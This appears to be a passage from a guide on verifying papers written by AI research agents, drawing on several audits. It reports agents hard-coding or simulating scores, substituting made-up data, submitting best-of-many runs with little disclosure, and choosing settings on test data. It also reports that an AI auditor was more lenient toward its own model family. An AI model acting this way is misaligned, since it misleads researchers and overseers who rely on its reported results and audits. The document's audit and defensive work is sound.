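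By Abid's count, teams disagreed on 242 papers, or 11% of the roughly 2,200 in the challenge, but the rate must be higher among papers that more than one team tried. A single attempt at each of those 242 papers would have produced a verdict with no sign that it was in doubt. Repeated attempts are therefore an easy way to find the verdicts that a person should check, by comparing the two logbooks and looking for the first command, setting or unit that differs.

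Checking accusations a second time protects authors, and it is the right priority when a false accusation can damage someone's career, but it does not catch false confirmations. If one match in ten is invalid, as in the *ReproBridge* audit, a large event could publish many false confirmations, and few authors will complain about an error in their favor. A random sample of the confirmed claims should get the same second check. The STAI-X conference, with 36 papers, was small enough for people to review every request.

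### When the checker runs on the author's model

If the research agent in the fine-tuning example and the checker run on the same model in separate sessions, the check counts as independent for some parts of the job but not for others.

Using the same model as agent and checker hardly matters for the arithmetic. If the checker runs the agent's scripts in a clean container and gets 81.2%, the GPU computed that number, and it would be the same if another model or a person had run the command. The choice of model matters more when the checker has to make a decision. In the *ReproBridge* case of the four distances, Claude Sonnet 5 added them instead of averaging them. A second session of the same model could easily make the same guess, and the two matching errors would look like a confirmation. The same risk applies to reading the code for bugs and deciding whether a shortcut is acceptable.

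There is a little evidence on the last of these. Wang, Meng and colleagues had two models audit the same matching results to see whether their findings depended on the auditor. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the study's main auditor, and Claude Opus 5.

| Model that produced the results | Matches | Rejections by GPT-5.6 Sol | Rejections by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 869 | 173 | 119 |
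| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 805 | 63 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 838 | 51 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 961 | 43 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 was a more lenient auditor than GPT-5.6 Sol throughout. It rejected about two-thirds as many results from Gemini and from the older Claude model. It rejected 4 results from Claude Sonnet 5, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 51, and none of its own.

The pattern in the table is what one would expect if a model overlooks or excuses the kinds of shortcut it would take itself, but there are other possible explanations. The newer Claude models may take subtler shortcuts that Opus 5 would miss in anyone's work, or GPT-5.6 Sol may have been too strict with them. The human review found that most of GPT-5.6 Sol's rejections were right, but it covered only eight papers. None of the results came from a GPT model, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is equally forgiving of its own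 family. The pattern is still a good reason not to let a model be the only auditor of its own work.

Using two different auditors helps even if neither is the author. Against the human verdicts, GPT-5.6 Sol missed 8 of the 39 invalid outcomes and Claude Opus 5 missed 15. Only about three would get past both models if their misses were unrelated, and eight would if Claude Opus 5 missed everything that GPT-5.6 Sol missed. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the true number is probably between three and eight.

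A re-run by the same model that produced the original result can be used to check whether the released files produce the reported number, provided that the model starts in a new session with the files and without the author's conversation or conclusions. It is a weak check on anything that requires judgment. For a report's important results, a model from another company should read the code and audit the logs, and a person should review a sample that includes some of the results that matched.

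The checker can also rely less on any model's judgment. A script that runs without an agent gives the same evidence whoever wrote it, and an ordinary program can compare its output with the report. If the machine records commands and file changes somewhere the agent can't write to, a model inclined to overlook an edited result has much less opportunity to do so.

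## What re-running catches and what it passes

A checker can clean the folder, cut off the network, run the author's command, get 81.4% and still have confirmed a bad result. The re-run uses the author's code and data, so it repeats any fault in them. Two audits of papers written by AI research agents give an idea of how often this happens.

### Two audits of agent-written papers

In *FABSCORE* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues had an AI coding agent check 6,978 results in 144 papers that came with code. Three automated research systems had written 90 of the papers, and the other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. The agent listed every figure, and every number in the tables and results sections, as a separate claim. It first compared each claim with the code and any saved logs, and ran the code only if that didn't settle the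 claim.

The agent confirmed 50.0% of the claims and could not settle 28.8%, for example because code was missing or an experiment took too long. It labeled the other 21.2%, or 1,479 claims, as fabricated, a label that covers any disagreement between a paper and its code or results, including honest bugs. In 99 of these claims, the code used different data from those in the paper. In 206, the experiment was right but the number was wrong. In the other 1,174, the code carried out a different experiment. Re-running the code could easily have reproduced the published numbers for many of these 1,174 claims, because those numbers may have come from the faulty code.

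Of the 206 wrong numbers, 177 (85.9%) already conflicted with the saved logs or result files. One paper by FARS, the newest of the three systems, reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where the results file had 2.2. The agent found only 21 (10.2%) of the wrong numbers by running the code. This split understates what re-running can find, because the agent read the files first and ran code only for claims that reading had not settled, so a number that both methods would have caught counts as found by reading. The agent could also verify a claim from saved files alone, so the 50.0% is not a success rate for re-runs.

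Six researchers reviewed the claims that the agent had flagged in 30 of the papers and agreed with 142 of the 144 claims, a precision of 98.6%. Precision doesn't measure how many faults the agent missed, and nobody searched the papers for those. It probably missed many. The agent ran in Claude Code, and when Chen and colleagues checked the same 30 papers with Codex, Codex flagged 337 claims and the reviewers confirmed 270. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, Claude Code found at most about half of the real faults. The 21.2% is therefore probably too low for these 144 papers. It is also a poor guide to other papers, since the rate for FARS was only 0.4%.

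The second audit covered a single research system, AutoSOTA, which had released 188 repositories. Shen and colleagues could not check 92 of them because a dataset or trained weights were unavailable (79 cases), the code was missing (ten) or there was no report (three). For the other 96, they re-ran the experiments and compared the code with the report by hand, starting from problems that three AI models had suggested.

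| Did the reported numbers reproduce? | Code fits the report | Code contradicts the report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| No | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Total | 68 | 28 | 96 |

The code contradicted the report in 24% of the repositories that reproduced and 32% of those that did not. With so few repositories, chance could explain the difference, so a match gave very little information about whether the code did what the report described. Reading the code was much better at finding these contradictions. ReAgent, the team's auditing system, read the code without running it and found seven of the eight that a re-run alone would have missed.

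Reading also raised false alarms. The published accuracy and recall imply that ReAgent flagged 39 repositories and that 16 of them had nothing wrong, so a person still has to check the flags. Reading alone would have passed 68 repositories, but only 25 of those reproduced their numbers when re-run. Most failed re-runs came from practical obstacles such as missing files and broken test scripts, so the numbers reported for the other 43 may well be genuine.

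### Code that does not do what the paper describes

The most blatant fault that a re-run can miss is a score written into the code. One Agents4Science submission reported that its method succeeded in 85.5% of attempts, plus or minus 4.5%. The paper defined success as reaching a goal within a fixed number of steps, but the evaluation script ignored the attempts and produced the score by adding random noise to 0.85. A re-run would give about 85% again. Changing the random seeds would not expose the problem, because the noise gives the scores a natural-looking spread.

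Anyone who reads such a script will notice the typed-in value, unless the script is long or the author has hidden it. Instead of reading the script, a checker can change an input that should affect the output and see whether the output changes. In the fine-tuning example, the checker could shuffle the correct answers in a copy of the test file, or test the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the script still prints 81.4% with shuffled answers, the score does not come from the model. Each test takes about ten minutes of GPU time, so both cost less than a dollar in total.

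The two audits found very different rates of typed-in scores. Chen and colleagues found that typed-in or simulated values replaced part of the experiment in 44.6% of the 1,174 claims, while Shen and colleagues found one case in 96 repositories. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a benchmark of 135 agent-written submissions, which failed about 1% of the judge's checks for hard-coded values. Three-quarters of the 1,174 claims came from the Agents4Science papers, so the high rate probably reflects how people and agents produced those submissions in 2025 more than how agents behave now.

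A score can also be real but come from a method other than the one the paper describes. One AutoSOTA report credited "propensity features", which are estimates of how likely each person was to receive a treatment, with cutting the error on a benchmark for treatment effects from 0.1829 to 0.1539. The code instead used an S-learner, which gives the model the treatment itself as an input. Someone who re-ran the code would have no reason to doubt the report, and readers would use propensity features for a gain that came from something else.

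Mismatches of this kind were the most common fault in the AutoSOTA audit, with ten cases. Four more reports described methods missing from the code, and another four gave settings the code did not use. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' benchmark, the typical examples were smaller, such as a paper that reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

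The checker should therefore find the lines of code that carry out each step in the methods section. If the code is hard to follow, the checker can switch off the component that supposedly produces the gain. Suppose the new fine-tuning method adds an extra training signal. Retraining one model without it takes 4 GPU-hours and costs $8, and if the score does not fall, the signal is not responsible for the gain. Reading only the paper is not enough. AI reviewers assessed the Agents4Science papers mainly from the text and raised concerns about only 13.8% of the 1,027 faulty claims that FabScore found there.

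A result can also reproduce when the code follows the paper but contains a bug. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* found coding errors in about a quarter of its papers, even though most results reproduced. Wrong formulas or metrics accounted for 24.0% of FabScore's 1,174 claims.

Suppose the test script in the fine-tuning example compares only the first character of each answer, so that "17" counts as correct when the right answer is "12". The checker can expose this by running the script on 20 answers they have already marked by hand. They can also reimplement just the test script and run the new version on the saved answers, which takes little work. Reimplementing the whole training program is a stronger check but can take days.

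### Scores that flatter the method

Test data leak into training when the model, or the person choosing its settings, has access to the test questions or answers before the test. Shen and colleagues found seven cases in their 96 repositories, which made it the second most common fault. In the fine-tuning example, the agent might have collected questions from a website that lists many of them twice and then split them at random into training and test sets. Some test questions would then also be in the training data, and the model could remember the answers. A re-run uses the same split, so it gives 81.4% again.

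Searching the training file for the test questions takes minutes, but it finds only exact or nearly exact copies. A better check is to test the models on new questions that the author has never had. Scores may drop simply because the new questions are harder, so the checker also needs to test the model without any fine-tuning. If that model scores about the same on the old and new questions while both fine-tuned models drop sharply, leakage is the likely cause. The new test set has to be fairly large. With 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone makes a score of 81% uncertain by about 2.4 points in either direction, so a small leak would go unnoticed.

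A valid test set can still give an inflated score if the author reports the best of many runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 evaluation in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their records show they knew what they were doing. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluation removed the selection that the task did not allow.

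If single runs in the fine-tuning example have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten runs will be about 0.8 points above the average, and the best of 20 about 0.9. An agent that compared its best run with an ordinary run of the baseline could get most of its 1.2-point gain this way even if its method were no better. Re-running with fresh seeds removes this selection effect, which re-running with the winning seed would reproduce.

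Re-running an experiment with new seeds does not correct for an agent choosing its settings by their test scores. If the agent tried 12 combinations of settings and kept the one that scored highest on the test set, part of that combination's lead is a fluke of those particular questions and will return with every new seed. One AutoSOTA report claimed that 12 rounds of optimization had raised a detection score from 99.31 to 99.42, and ReAgent got 99.42 again. If the agent judged each round on the test data, the re-run can't show how much of the 0.11-point gain is real. The checker needs either hidden test data or a complete record of the runs that the agent can't edit and that shows which data guided the choice.

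### Faulty data and misplaced numbers

A re-run starts from the data file the author supplies, so it repeats any mistake made while preparing that file. In 64 of FabScore's 99 data faults, the code used made-up data in place of the real data the paper described. If that made-up data is released with the code, a re-run will reproduce the paper's numbers exactly.

Accidental damage is harder to recognize. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Zhaohe Dong (2026) made 280 samples of 120 rows each from four physical-science datasets and damaged half of them, for instance by mixing units, swapping columns or shuffling the values to be predicted. A program written from the column descriptions caught 92 of the 140 damaged samples with no false alarms. An AI auditor caught 65 and flagged four of the 140 undamaged samples.

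The two methods caught different faults, and together they found 112. In one table, the AI auditor noticed that three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometers could not have an average radius of 1.6 picometers; the average was in a different unit. But the auditor caught none of the 20 tables with shuffled values or the 20 with duplicated rows. Finding those faults requires comparing many rows, which a program does better. A person can compare 20 random rows with the original source in about an hour, which would expose any fault that affects much of the file. Rebuilding the whole dataset is the most thorough check, but the SCORE teams that had to do this had a low success rate, which suggests keeping it for important results.

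A reported number can also be the real result of a different experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 256 numbers from 18 of the benchmark's submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were not results. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the right place in the agent's files and 53 did not. Of these 53, 47 were in the files as the result of something else, and six were in no file. The sample deliberately included many numbers that a program had already traced. After a correction for this, 81% of the unsupported numbers were results of something else.

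One paper gave 0.045 as its method's error, but this was the standard deviation from a different experiment. Another reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that figure came from the baseline run. In a third, an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

A re-run would regenerate all of these files, and a checker who searched the output for 0.9992 would find it. Searching for the value alone accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The checker should instead identify the experiment that the sentence or table cell describes, run it, and read the score under its label.

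Alfaqeeh and colleagues automated part of this with a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the results files. It also tests whether slightly different, wrong values would fit the labels just as well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. It certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others were also correct, so a person should check an uncertified number before calling it wrong. A language model given the same evidence accepted 95% of the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. Authors could prevent most of these errors by using a script to copy the numbers from the results files into the paper.

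### Results that reproduce but do not hold up

Sometimes the code, the data and the reported number are all correct, but the conclusion depends on a choice the author could reasonably have made differently. Large studies in economics and finance have measured how often this happens.

Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) reproduced most of the published claims in 110 articles and then varied the analyses, as reported in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*. Of the estimates that had been statistically significant, 72% stayed significant and kept their direction. The median effect was 99% of the published size, so many of the failures may have been results that were only just significant to begin with. More experienced research teams found lower robustness, possibly because they knew better where to look for weaknesses, in which case the 72% figure is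 somewhat too high.

Gao and Xiao varied the analyses much more widely. They examined 324 finance papers that use natural experiments, which are events such as a new trading rule that affects some firms but not others. AI agents listed the choices behind each paper's main estimate, such as which firms to include or how to define the outcome. The median paper involved 26 choices. The agents combined the reasonable options for each paper's four to eight most important choices, producing 62,409 analyses in total. An analysis counted as supporting a claim if the effect had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10.

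For claims the agents had reproduced, an average of 41% of the analyses supported the published result, compared with 14% for the other claims. A successful reproduction is therefore evidence of robustness, but more than half of the alternative analyses still failed to support the result. When the agents applied their standard method for calculating uncertainty to the paper's own analysis, it supported the reproduced claim in 81% of cases. With one choice changed, an average of 64% of the analyses supported the claim, and with three or more changed, 47% did. In 50 of 306 claims, a single choice decided the outcome.

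These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the agents had to rebuild most of the data from newer versions of the databases. Gao and Xiao also warn that a sound result won't necessarily survive every alternative, since some add noise that can hide a real effect.

The ten management papers in *When AI Analysts Disagree* are a cleaner test, because the agents had the authors' files and reproduced every original estimate. For two papers, none of the valid alternative analyses gave a significant effect in the published direction. The best-supported conclusion held in 78% of its valid alternatives. One of the two failures was a randomized study. Its effect kept the published sign in 77% of the analyses but was never significant when the agents used a test that matched how the study had assigned people. In five of the ten papers, the authors called a result robust when their own data did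 not support the claim. The individual percentages are open to dispute because there were only ten papers and an AI agent decided which alternatives were valid.

In the fine-tuning example, the equivalent check is to repeat the comparison with other learning rates, model sizes or prompts. If the new method wins at only one learning rate, 81.4% and 80.2% may both be correct, but they are weak evidence for using the method with a different model.

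### Whether re-running is worth its cost

A checker might reasonably skip the re-run and spend the money on reading code. Reading logs found 177 of FabScore's 206 wrong numbers, and running code found 21. A match is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a tenth of reported results are wrong, and re-runs fail for a third of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. A match then lowers the probability that a result is wrong only from 10% to about 7%.

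But some failures appear only when someone runs the code. Zhaohe Dong built 74 small packages from scientific programs, each with a log, a results file and a report, and planted one fault in each. In 49 packages, the three files were inconsistent. In the other 25, all three contained the same wrong value. A program that traced every reported number to its source caught all 49 inconsistencies and none of the 25 consistent errors. Re-running the programs caught all but four of the 74 faults. In those four, the correct value was so close to zero that the error fell within the tolerance.

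An AI auditor flagged 23 of the 25 consistent errors without running anything, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Two of its 23 findings were based on wrong calculations. This approach worked only because the programs were tiny, since nobody can work out the score of a four-hour training run by reading the script.

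Running the code also exposes problems that leave no trace in a log, such as a missing file, an unlisted library, or a number that came from an older version of the program. Gao and Xiao cite a study that re-ran the code of 168 finance research teams on the same raw data and reproduced their exact results only 52% of the time. Most of the other checks also need code that runs. Once the environment works, the checker can shuffle the answers, change the seeds or try another learning rate with little extra work.

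The best approach is to combine the checks. In the calculation above, if they exposed 80% of wrong results instead of a third, a result that passed them all would have about a 2% chance of being wrong. They should start with the cheapest, as in this order for the fine-tuning example:

| Check | GPU cost | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each number to the experiment it describes | $0 | Misplaced and miscopied numbers |
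| Compare the code and data files with the paper | $0 | Typed-in scores, a different method, leakage, made-up data |
| Run the test script on hand-marked and shuffled answers | Less than $1 | Scoring bugs, typed-in scores |
| Retrain and test both methods with fresh seeds | $48 | Invented logs, outdated numbers, lucky seeds |
| Test the retrained models on new questions | $2, plus the work of writing the questions | Leakage, settings chosen on the test set |
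| Repeat the comparison with another learning rate | $48 per rate | A gain that depends on one setting |
| Reimplement the method from its description | $48, plus days of work | Shared bugs, incomplete descriptions |

The first three checks cost almost nothing, so a checker can apply them to every result. They also prevent wasted GPU time. If the score is typed into the script, there is no reason to spend $48 on retraining, and if the paper and code describe different methods, the checker has to decide which one to run before retraining.

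A random sample of the results that pass the first three checks should still get a full re-run, because checks that only compare files miss any error that is consistent across those files. Using new test questions, changing the settings or reimplementing the experiment takes much more work, and makes sense mainly for the one or two results that other people will build on.
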